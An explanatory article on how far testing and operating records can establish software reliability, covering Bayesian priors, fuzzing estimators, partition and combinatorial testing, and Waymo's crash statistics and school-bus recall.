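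Requiring the new inputs to match the old pattern exactly seems too strict for modest claims. If a fraction q of them falls outside it, the failure rate can rise by at most q. An auditor who wants to claim a failure rate of one in a thousand can therefore tolerate a mismatch of one in 10,000. For a claim of one in a billion, the mismatch must be rarer than one in a billion, and it's hard to see how anyone could show that.

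Records can also mislead because of conditions nobody thought to write down. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. The jammer severely tested the developer's claim and exposed a fault that years of records from places with good GPS reception could not have revealed.

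The records must also include every failure, and each run must start afresh. An operating system that carries something over from one session to the next does not meet the second condition. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of Linux, which uses leftover memory contents to help generate random numbers.

Aviation regulators rely on good development practices rather than a better statistical method. The industry's 1992 software guidelines, DO-178B, which Littlewood quotes, prescribe such practices but set no numerical requirement for software errors, because no available method could estimate their probability with enough confidence. Littlewood agrees that the practices are necessary but finds no evidence that they guarantee a failure rate of 10^-9. He also distinguishes the reliability engineers can achieve from what they can demonstrate in advance. The service records of airliners then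 in use had borne out the claims made before they flew, but the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket showed that equally competent engineers could be wrong.

### From a clean record to the next flight

A passenger cares about the chance that the program will fail on the next flight, and to calculate it an auditor needs a prior. In 1993 Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed how little a clean record supports when the auditor knows hardly anything else. One way to see this is to start by treating all failure rates λ as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, Bayes's rule gives λ the probability density t × e^(−λt). Averaging the chance of surviving another s hours, e^(−λs), over that density gives

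probability of surviving another s hours = t / (t + s)

When s equals t, the chance is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of getting through the next 1,000. This is the continuous-time version of Laplace's rule of succession. For the chance of a failure in the next ten hours to be one in a billion, t must be about 10^10 hours, the same figure as before.

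As with the loan program, a different prior can give a very different answer. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (Singpurwalla and Lai, 2020) compares several priors for a long series of trials. If the prior makes every possible number of successes equally likely, the probability that the program will never fail is still practically zero after n clean tests, provided that far more trials are to come. The physicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed placing extra probability on the two extremes, "always fails" and "never fails". With an extra quarter on each, the probability that the program will never fail becomes (n + 1)/(n + 3), or 99.8% after 1,000 clean tests. The same tests give a higher figure under Jeffreys's prior because it assigns a substantial probability to perfection from the start, and an auditor who uses it should be able to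 justify that assumption.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An auditor may be able to justify some beliefs about a program but not a complete prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives an example: "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than" one in a thousand. Peter Bishop, Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to use these partial priors. The method takes all complete priors consistent with the auditor's belief and reports the result from the one least favourable to the claim.

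Suppose an auditor is examining a program that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Based on how engineers developed it, the auditor is 90% confident that it fails on at most one demand in 10,000. The auditor needs to support a weaker claim, that it fails on at most one in 1,000. The program then handles 1,000 random demands without failing.

To find the worst case, we place the probability where it does the claim the least good.

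- The 90% goes at exactly one in 10,000. A lower failure rate would make the clean run more probable, and the run would then count more strongly in the program's favour.
- The remaining 10% goes just above one in 1,000. There the claim is false, but the program still has the best possible chance of passing the tests.

A program with the lower rate has a 0.9999^1,000 = 90.5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and one with the higher rate has a 0.999^1,000 = 36.8% chance. The worst-case probability that the claim is true is therefore

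(0.9 × 0.905) / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) = 95.7%

With the assumed prior, about 830 failure-free tests would be enough for 95% confidence, compared with about 3,000 under the rule of three, which needs no prior. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that high prior confidence could reduce testing to a feasible amount.

Under this method, passing more tests does not raise the auditor's worst-case confidence in the original belief that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000. The worst case puts 90% of the probability at that rate and 10% just above it. Programs with these two rates are almost equally likely to pass any number of tests, so the confidence stays at 90% however long testing continues.

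For flight-control software, the same reasoning doesn't reduce testing time enough. Suppose the auditor is 90% confident that the failure rate is below 10^-11 per hour and wants 95% confidence that it is below 10^-10. That takes about 8.3 billion failure-free hours, or some 950,000 years for one copy. Starting with 90% confidence that the program has no faults at all helps more. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a formula for this case. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of the probability is concentrated near a failure rate of 1/t, where t is the length of the failure-free run. Supporting a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on the next ten-hour flight then takes about 390 million failure-free hours, which 10,000 copies could complete in four and a half years.

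But ordinary testing can't establish the 90%, and it is a bold assumption that a complex program is that likely to have no faults. If the auditor has no further beliefs about how bad a faulty program might be, a single failure also reduces the guaranteed chance of surviving the next flight to zero, and no later run of successes can raise it. This is because the failure shows that the program isn't perfect, and the auditor's stated beliefs don't exclude a terrible one. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that the partial prior strongly influences the result at extremely high reliability.

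They also consider what to do when a test finds a fault. Engineers might fix it and restart the count from zero, but Littlewood and David Wright had shown that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. Suppose the target is a 99% chance that the program will handle the next 46 demands. Under a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. With one failure on the record, the program needs a total of 9,229. An auditor who accepts only a few features of that prior and assumes the worst case for the rest needs 46,861 demands without a failure, or 52,320 with one failure.

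### Systems that can be tested enough

Some researchers object that engineers give up too easily on measuring software reliability. Ashmore (2014), drawing on his work at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that even a rough figure is useful. Suppose a program and a mechanical part back each other up, and the mechanical part fails with probability 10^-2. A third component has no backup and fails with probability 10^-5. If engineers treat the program as practically perfect, they will try to improve the third component. But if the program also fails with probability 10^-2, independently of the mechanical part, both will fail together with probability 10^-4, so the pair is a greater danger than the third component.

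Ashmore also shows that large numbers of tests can be run quickly. About 4.61 million random tests without a failure support a failure rate of no more than one in a million per demand, with 99% confidence. His laboratory tested a control algorithm already in service at 320 cases a second on each processor core. He estimates that a 32-core computer could try every possible input to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes/no flags within a day. There are 2^27 such inputs, about 134 million, so at 320 cases a second per core the test would take under four hours. If the program has no memory and the checker is right about every answer, this test leaves no untested region and needs no operational profile.

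Nuclear shutdown systems act only on demand and have more modest reliability targets than flight-control software. At the British power station Sizewell B, the main protection software was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts agreed that the evidence at licensing supported only one failure in 1,000, and a reassessment of the plant's overall safety found that this was enough. Supporting the original figure with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 failure-free demands, and Littlewood reports that engineers later ran a test on that scale.

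Butler and Finelli make a similar exception for systems that rarely receive an input. These systems need fewer tests because the expected test time depends on how many inputs the system receives during its mission. The table shows the expected test time to see one failure if the target is still a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over ten hours and each test takes a tenth of a second.

| Inputs in operation | Expected test time |
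|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They warn that a tenth of a second is optimistic, because slow systems usually do more work on each input and checking the answers also takes time. More importantly, designers cannot slow a flight-control program to one input a day. Ashmore agrees that real-time software is a problem, since for a rate of one in a million per hour his 4.61 million tests become 4.61 million hours, which he says is "stretching the bounds of plausibility". His case is compatible with theirs because he is mostly describing programs that respond to separate demands and can run much faster in the laboratory than in use.

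### Machine-learning components

Most of these methods date from when people wrote programs by hand. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out that earlier work on conservative Bayesian inference dealt with tests without failures, the result assessors would expect for a nuclear protection system. AI systems do fail in operation, so the calculation has to allow for failures.

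Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, extend the method to classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. One example is a monitor that checks a self-driving car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. It can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real one. In an invented log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor makes two mistakes of each kind. A less detailed log would record four failures without separating needless interventions from missed dangers, which have very different consequences. Salako and Muhammad find that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to interpret them cautiously.

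Analysts also have difficulty telling which decisions were failures. If the monitor makes the car brake and nothing bad happens, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, often by simulation, and Salako and Muhammad assume in their model that this reconstruction is correct. They also treat decisions as independent, which they admit is only approximately true of consecutive decisions. At ten decisions a second, 50,000 decisions would cover less than an hour and a half of driving, and for much of that time the scene would barely change from one decision to the next.

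The calculation applies to one version of the software in a narrow set of conditions, such as dry city streets in daylight at 10 to 15 metres per second. The 50,000 decisions are not a random sample of the decisions the monitor would make at night, at higher speeds or after an update.

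## Automated bug hunting and the bugs not yet seen

A program that opens image files can handle more than a thousand a second, while flight-control software takes inputs at the pace of a flight. Security researchers use that speed in fuzzing, in which a tool called a fuzzer feeds a program millions of generated inputs, often made by randomly changing valid files, and records every crash. Böhme and Falk (2020) report in *Fuzzing* that Google had run fuzzers on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016 and had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome with them.

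A fuzzing campaign eventually stops finding bugs. If 100 million independent inputs produce no crash, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 in 100 million on the chance of a crash per input. But this bound applies to inputs drawn from the fuzzer, not from the operational profile, which describes the inputs the program receives in use. For example, most people who open image files open ordinary photographs, while an attacker looks for a file that does harm.

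The absence of crashes is also evidence only about faults that cause crashes. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) describes crash checks as "sound but not complete". A crash shows a real fault, but a faulty program may never crash, such as one that swaps red and blue in every picture. The paper recommends planting many small artificial faults in the program and counting how many the tests miss.

### The chance that the next input shows something new

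A fuzzer can record what the program did on each input even when nothing crashed. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the British codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses such a record to estimate how much is still missing from it:

chance that the next input shows a new behaviour ≈ number of behaviours seen exactly once / number of inputs

Suppose a fuzzer has tried 1,000 inputs and the program has behaved in eight different ways. Four of these behaviours account for 996 inputs, and the other four occurred once each. The estimated chance that the next input produces a new behaviour is 4/1,000, or 0.4%, so the auditor can expect to wait about 250 inputs to see one.

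This works if the inputs come independently from one unchanging source, because each of the 1,000 was then equally likely to come last. The last input showed a new behaviour only if no other input showed it, and four of the 1,000 inputs meet that condition. The chance that the last input showed a new behaviour was therefore 4/1,000, and the chance for the next one is nearly the same.

Ecologists use this estimate for species they have not yet caught. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it and related methods to software. In the main example, Böhme ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. He counted each path, a distinct route through the program's code, as a species.

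| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7.0 in a million | 0.76 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | About 1.5 minutes | About 15 minutes |

AFL's own display showed only how long ago it had found its latest path. That was 18 minutes at the first reading and 31 seconds at the second, which would have suggested that discoveries were speeding up.

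The program had not crashed by either time. A first crash would be a new behaviour, so Böhme treats the Good-Turing estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes a crash. If the inputs are independent, the rule of three gives a much lower figure for crashes alone after 24 hours, about 0.024 in a million. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for judging how much of the program's behaviour the fuzzer has yet to produce. It is a best guess, not a confidence bound. If every recorded behaviour has occurred at least twice, the estimate is zero, although the true chance of a new behaviour may not be.

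Ecologists also have a formula for the number of species still missing, which is roughly

(number seen once)² / (2 × number seen twice)

After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 paths, 70 of them exactly twice. The formula gives about 1,430 missing paths, for a total of about 6,370. That estimate was too high, because a full week of fuzzing found only 5,392 paths, and the formula then gave a total of 5,408. The 24-hour estimate of about 107 missing paths was too low, because AFL later found roughly 300 more.

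Böhme's forecasts of code coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests have run, did better. Eight of 11 were within one percentage point. He made the worst forecast ten minutes into the campaign, when coverage was 70.5%. He predicted 71.7% for five minutes later, but coverage reached 83.3%. He also tested the estimators on six programs over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing and found their errors reasonably small, and smaller in longer campaigns.

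### Fuzzers that learn from their results

Böhme attributes the sudden rise in coverage to the way AFL chooses inputs. AFL records which parts of the code run on each input. When an input reaches new code, AFL keeps it and changes it further. This is called greybox fuzzing, because the fuzzer gets some information from inside the program. Blackbox fuzzers don't use any information about what the program did with earlier inputs.

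A blackbox fuzzer has a one-in-a-million chance of opening the six-digit combination lock on each try. If the lock's program runs a different piece of code after each correct digit, a greybox fuzzer can find the first digit, keep it, vary only the second, and continue this way through the sixth, which takes at most 60 tries. Once it has found five digits, its chance of opening the lock on the next try is one in ten.

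The argument for the Good-Turing estimate fails here because the source of the inputs changes, and the next input is much more likely to open the lock than the early ones were. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the remaining risk for fuzzers that learn. They call the problem adaptive bias and propose new estimators to correct for it.

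The estimate can also be too high when testers count pieces of code instead of whole paths, because one input can then reveal many new pieces at once. Lee and Böhme (2025) give an invented example in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*. Most inputs run 20 to 30 pieces of code, but the 100th takes a rare route through about 1,000, and the number of pieces seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives an estimated probability of 10.21, but a probability cannot exceed 1.

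They solve this by counting inputs instead of pieces. Only three of the 100 inputs ran any code that no other input ran, so the estimate is 3%. They adapted this method from one that the statisticians Ma and Chao devised with Chinese poetry in mind, where certain characters also tend to appear together. On eight real programs, its median error was a fifth of the Good-Turing estimate's. It also did better with greybox fuzzers, though its theory assumes that the source of inputs doesn't change.

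An estimate that is too high wastes machine time, but one that is too low is more dangerous because the auditor may stop testing early and report that the system is safer than the campaign established.

Even a perfect estimate would apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate from its starting files and its rules for changing them. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reachable Coverage* that a fuzzer cannot find bugs in code it cannot reach, and that there is no general way to work out which code that is. The bridging assumption is therefore that future inputs will come from the same process as past ones, which excludes inputs written by hand or generated by a different fuzzer.

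### What the next bug costs

Böhme and Falk asked how many more bugs testers could find with more machines. They ran AFL and another fuzzer, LibFuzzer, on almost 300 programs, using over four years of processor time. With 512 machines, LibFuzzer could find in under a minute the bugs that had taken it nearly six hours with one. But each additional bug found in the same time required multiplying the number of machines.

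A hypothetical program with five bugs left shows why. The fuzzer hits the first bug once in 10^8 inputs, the second once in 10^9, and so on up to 10^12. At 1,500 inputs a second, the first takes about 18 hours to find and the last about 21 years. Each bug takes ten times as long to find as the one before. In real programs the factor varies, and Böhme and Falk give doubling as an example.

The researchers simulated running hundreds of machines on each program. They took the records of ordinary campaigns and divided the times, as if more machines had done the same work faster with no time lost to coordination. They expect that real campaigns would need more machines than this estimate. The pattern was also irregular in places. For the network tool Wireshark, 64 simulated machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. For another program, libxml2, coverage suddenly rose after a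 quiet period, so a long wait without discoveries does not prove that none are coming.

These results are fairly good news for a defender whose attacker uses the same fuzzer. Suppose 25,000 machines find nothing, but 2.5 million find five serious bugs in a month. After the defender fixes those five, Böhme and Falk's pattern suggests that an attacker would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find at most five more. An attacker with a better way of choosing inputs could find them without that increase.

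### Classes of inputs presumed alike

An auditor can try to choose better tests instead of running more. In partition testing, the auditor divides the input space into classes of inputs that the program should handle in the same way, then tests one or a few from each. For example, a program might take three side lengths and report whether the triangle is equilateral, isosceles or scalene. An auditor could test one triangle of each type.

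The bridging assumption is that each class is homogeneous: the program is right on every member of the class or wrong on every member. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, argue that this assumption is very hard to justify. The program may be right about a triangle with sides 3, 3 and 3 but wrong about equilateral triangles with very long sides. The auditor could put long-sided triangles in a separate class, but would know to do so only if they already suspected the fault. An auditor who could show that every class was homogeneous would in effect have proved that most of the testing was unnecessary.

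Hamlet and Taylor then compared partition testing with random testing in simulations. Building on a model by Joe Duran and Simeon Ntafos, they gave each class of inputs its own failure rate and calculated the chance that a set of tests would find at least one failure. In every version of the model, random testing was at least 80% as effective as partition testing with the same number of tests. In one case, 32 random tests did as well, on average, as 25 tests spread over 25 classes. Making the classes more homogeneous hardly changed the comparison.

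They especially criticize using partition testing to show that a program is reliable. If an auditor tests one input from each of 100 classes and finds no failures, the result supports high confidence only that the program fails on fewer than about one input in 25. Choosing the classes cleverly doesn't make up for running so few tests.

Partition testing did clearly better than random testing when some classes had much higher failure rates than the program as a whole and random tests rarely reached them. Hamlet and Taylor therefore recommend "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code likely to be faulty, such as a routine written by the least experienced programmer or changed late in the project. These can be severe tests for the suspected faults. But once programmers fix those faults, passing the same tests shows little about the rest of the program.

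Their comparison uses invented failure rates, and they acknowledge that it needs checking against real programs. When partition testing is about as informative as random testing, the 1-in-25 figure follows from the number of tests, so it doesn't depend on the simulations.

### Combinations of a few settings

Combinatorial testing requires a different assumption, that every fault depends on only a few settings at a time. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, give the example of a microwave oven that fails when the power is on "High" and the time is 20 minutes. Any test that combines these two settings will reveal the fault, whatever the other settings are.

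In a worked example from Kuhn and colleagues, a device has 20 settings with ten possible values each, which makes 10^20 combinations. There are 4,845 ways to choose four of the 20 settings, and each choice has 10^4 combinations of values, so there are 48,450,000 four-way combinations to cover. Each test gives a value to all 20 settings and therefore covers 4,845 of these. If no two tests covered the same four-way combination, 10,000 tests would be enough. Some overlap is unavoidable, and they estimate that about 20,000 are needed in practice.

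| Combinations to cover | Fewest tests conceivable | Tests in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Every two settings | 100 | 180 |
| Every four settings | 10,000 | About 20,000 |
| All 20 settings | 10^20 | 10^20 |

If no fault in the device needs more than four conditions to trigger it, the 20,000 tests will expose every fault, even though they cover only one in five quadrillion possible inputs.

The assumption is powerful because it excludes faults that affect very few inputs. On the loan form, a fault that depends on six of the 20 fields affects one form in 64, and 3,000 random tests would almost certainly find it. The same tests would almost certainly miss a fault that depends on all 20 fields, because it affects only a single form.

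Kuhn and Wallace both worked on earlier studies of how many conditions had to combine to trigger real faults. One examined 342 medical device recalls caused by software faults. Testing every pair of settings could have found 97% of the 109 faults with detailed enough records, and the most complex needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, more than 70% of recorded failures needed only one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. On NASA's Deep Space 1 mission, another team found that testing all pairs caught over 80% of some types of bug in the planning software, but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

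This evidence comes mostly from faults that somebody triggered and reported, so it may miss a fault that needs ten conditions, which would seldom cause a failure. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards institute where Kuhn worked, partly answers this by citing studies in which tests of four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing found. But exhaustive testing is possible only when the input space is small. NIST accepts that testing can't be guaranteed to find all defects, and *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, a summary of six studies, calls the data "certainly not conclusive".

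The limit of six is also a finding about accidental bugs. A programmer who wants to hide a behaviour can make it depend on as many conditions as they like.

Most real settings have far more than ten values, so auditors have to group the values into classes and test one from each, which relies again on the assumption behind partition testing. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on the order of events. Even a fault that depends on a single condition can be missed if no test includes the value that triggers it. The software that destroyed the first Ariane 5 failed because the rocket's horizontal velocity was higher than that of Ariane 4. Testing every combination of Ariane 4's velocities with other settings would not have exposed the fault.

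### Code that ran many times and was still wrong

After one day of fuzzing, AFL had run 97% of the statements in libjpeg-turbo, which is high code coverage. Its input coverage, the share of possible inputs it had tried, was still very low. AFL had tried about 125 million inputs, and there are more than 10^240 different files of just 100 bytes.

A line of code can be right for some values and wrong for others. Kuhn and colleagues describe how the American warship USS Yorktown lost its computer network after a zero in one database field made a program divide by zero. The division works for every other value, so tests can run that line any number of times without exposing the fault. If the number has 32 bits and tests choose it at random, a million runs have about a 0.02% chance of including zero.

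Testers who aim for high code coverage are in effect doing partition testing, where each class is the set of inputs that run a given line. Hamlet and Taylor point out that these classes overlap, because most inputs run many lines. Two inputs may both run one line and differ everywhere else, so there is little reason to expect the program to be right on both or wrong on both.

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found old flaws in widely used open-source software. One was in FFmpeg, a library that browsers, phones and streaming services use to process video. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that automated testing tools had run into the flaw many times without detecting it. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that FFmpeg thanked the company for working patches, which is good evidence that the flaw was real, but the account of the earlier testing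 comes from Anthropic itself.

Anthropic's model had white-box access, meaning it could read the source code. PC Gamer quotes the company describing how it ran the model repeatedly over FFmpeg's code repository. A reader of the code can work out which values would make a line fail, while a fuzzer has to produce one of those values before it can record a crash.

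## Self-driving cars, from total miles to stopped school buses

Unlike a fuzzer, which generates its own inputs, a driverless taxi gets its inputs from real traffic. Passengers choose where it goes and other road users determine what it meets there, so its miles come from something close to the operational profile. Developers can therefore make a simple argument that their cars are safe by adding up the miles and counting the crashes.

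### How many miles would be enough

Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died in crashes, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher.

A test requires the fewest miles if nobody dies. Even then, by the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than human drivers'. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

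Kalra and Paddock expected that driverless cars would sometimes kill people, so they also worked out how many miles it would take to measure the death rate. After x deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate. A 20% margin requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, or about 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers.

It takes longer still to show that the cars are better than people. Suppose their true death rate, λ, is 20% below the human rate, H. The distance needed is

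n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of approving a fleet that is no better than human drivers to 5%. The 0.842 gives a fleet that is 20% better an 80% chance of passing. The result is about 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the 100 cars. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces the distance to 5 billion miles, but the better fleet would then fail half the time. With both terms included, testing for an improvement of only 5% takes 215 billion miles.

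Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so they take far fewer miles to measure.

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Rate no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
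| Rate 20% better than the human one (80% chance of passing) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The journal version, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to safety* (2016), has the same mileages and adds two warnings. First, test miles must include the conditions people drive in, in the same proportions, so if 10% of human miles are in snow, 10% of the test miles must be too. Second, developers will change their cars during a test that lasts for years, and the changed cars may need still more test miles.

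Both versions conclude that developers cannot establish the cars' safety by test-driving alone before releasing them. Kalra disclosed that her spouse was a principal engineer on Google's driverless-car project and stated that neither her spouse nor Google had influenced the work.

### Waymo's miles and its human benchmark

Google's project had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote, and it later became the taxi company Waymo. Waymo reports on its safety page that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That total is slightly below RAND's 275 million. Most of those miles come from running a taxi service, so the total does not contradict the conclusion about testing before release.

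Waymo compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
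| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The gap between 3 and 58 crashes is far too large to be luck, even though 3 is a small number. If the 58 is treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in serious crashes is about 85% to 99%.

The comparison depends heavily on how Waymo calculates the human crash rate. It starts with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven, and keeps only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the counties where it operates. Because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, it gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. The second rate is the fair one to compare with Waymo's.

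The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for this. Without that correction, the expected number would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction from 82% to about 74%. The other two rows have no such correction.

The benchmark covers all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. This suits a claim about replacing the average driver, but a sober, careful driver would be harder to beat. Waymo does not adjust for time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, made a stricter comparison using insurance claims from 25 million miles of driving. Waymo reports that its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent-model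 cars.

Waymo's researchers published the method in peer-reviewed papers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo has since applied the method to newer data, which anyone can download. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation institute, said in a Waymo post (2026) that the consistency across cities helps support the conclusions. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed the 45 most serious crashes from several months of 2025. In the crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault, a wheel came off, which was arguably a mechanical failure rather than a software error.

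thevergetoday.pages.dev quotes a letter from Cathy Chase, the president of a road-safety group, who objects that Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty. An empty car has nobody in it to injure, so its injury rate is lower however it drives. Waymo accepts that this accounts for part of the benefit. But it counts injuries to everyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Since airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes, empty seats probably explain little of the difference.

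Chase's group also points out that about 80% of Waymo's crashes are rear-end collisions, compared with about 30% for human drivers nationally. The share is high mainly because other types of crash have fallen further. In Waymo's data, injury crashes in which one vehicle hits another from behind are 48% below the benchmark, with 88 where 169 would be expected, while injury crashes at intersections are 96% below it.

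### What the record allows about deaths

At RAND's human rate, about three people would have died over 271.3 million miles. Waymo does not publish fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. It includes them under "serious injury or worse". That category contains about three crashes, so at most about three of the crashes in the comparison were fatal.

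The true number of fatal crashes involving a Waymo car could be higher. Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the police report in time, and it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked.

The next table shows what each possible number of deaths would establish.

| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Miles needed to get the bound down to 1.09 |
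|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

Even with no deaths, Waymo's record through June 2026 is too short to show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher than the rate RAND used for human drivers. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week and must have passed 275 million miles in July, but that total is enough only if nobody has died.

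RAND's rate is also a rough standard for city taxis because it covers the whole country, including freeways and motorcycles. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because when two human drivers collide and someone dies, both drivers' miles go into the rate, but a death in a crash with a Waymo car counts against Waymo's miles only.

The case that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths therefore rests on the serious-injury figures and the assumption that whatever prevents serious injuries prevents deaths about as well. This is plausible, because speeding, drunk driving and distraction contribute to many fatal crashes, and the cars are designed to avoid all three. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But simulating crashes that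 people caused cannot reveal a new kind of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

### Stopped school buses

A school bus letting children on or off flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, and drivers must wait until it has finished. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that in September 2025 the Atlanta television station WXIA-TV aired video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. NHTSA opened an inquiry on October 17.

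Meanwhile the school district in Austin, Texas, had used cameras on its buses to document 19 illegal passes between the start of the school year and November 20. One car went by moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. According to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026), the district wrote that five of the passes happened in November, after Waymo updated its software to solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools when children were arriving and leaving, and Waymo refused.

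On December 10 Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would in some circumstances start moving again before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. Waymo had finished installing new software on November 17, so the recall required no further work.

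The violations continued. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026), published in early January, put Austin's count at 20. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) put it at 23 by the end of the month. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. Waymo maintained that the update had "meaningfully improved" its cars' behaviour (Lung and Carlson, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, 2026). Four more violations in two months, after 19 in three months, are consistent with an improvement, but the numbers are small and the two months included the winter holidays.

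The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but has no power to enforce safety rules, opened its own investigation on January 23. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the board's preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on January 12. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

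In that case, the car correctly stopped, then relied on a remote assistant's mistaken answer and passed the bus. An audit of the driving software alone could not have found the mistake, because the remote assistant was also part of the system. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of any of the incidents.

In November 2026 NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened another, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that a majority of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 17, 2025. The update therefore did not end the problem, but it may still have reduced it. Waymo was driving far more miles after the update than before, and NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents or of encounters with buses. Waymo replied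 that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools are closed for much of the summer, and a citation requires someone to notice and report the violation.

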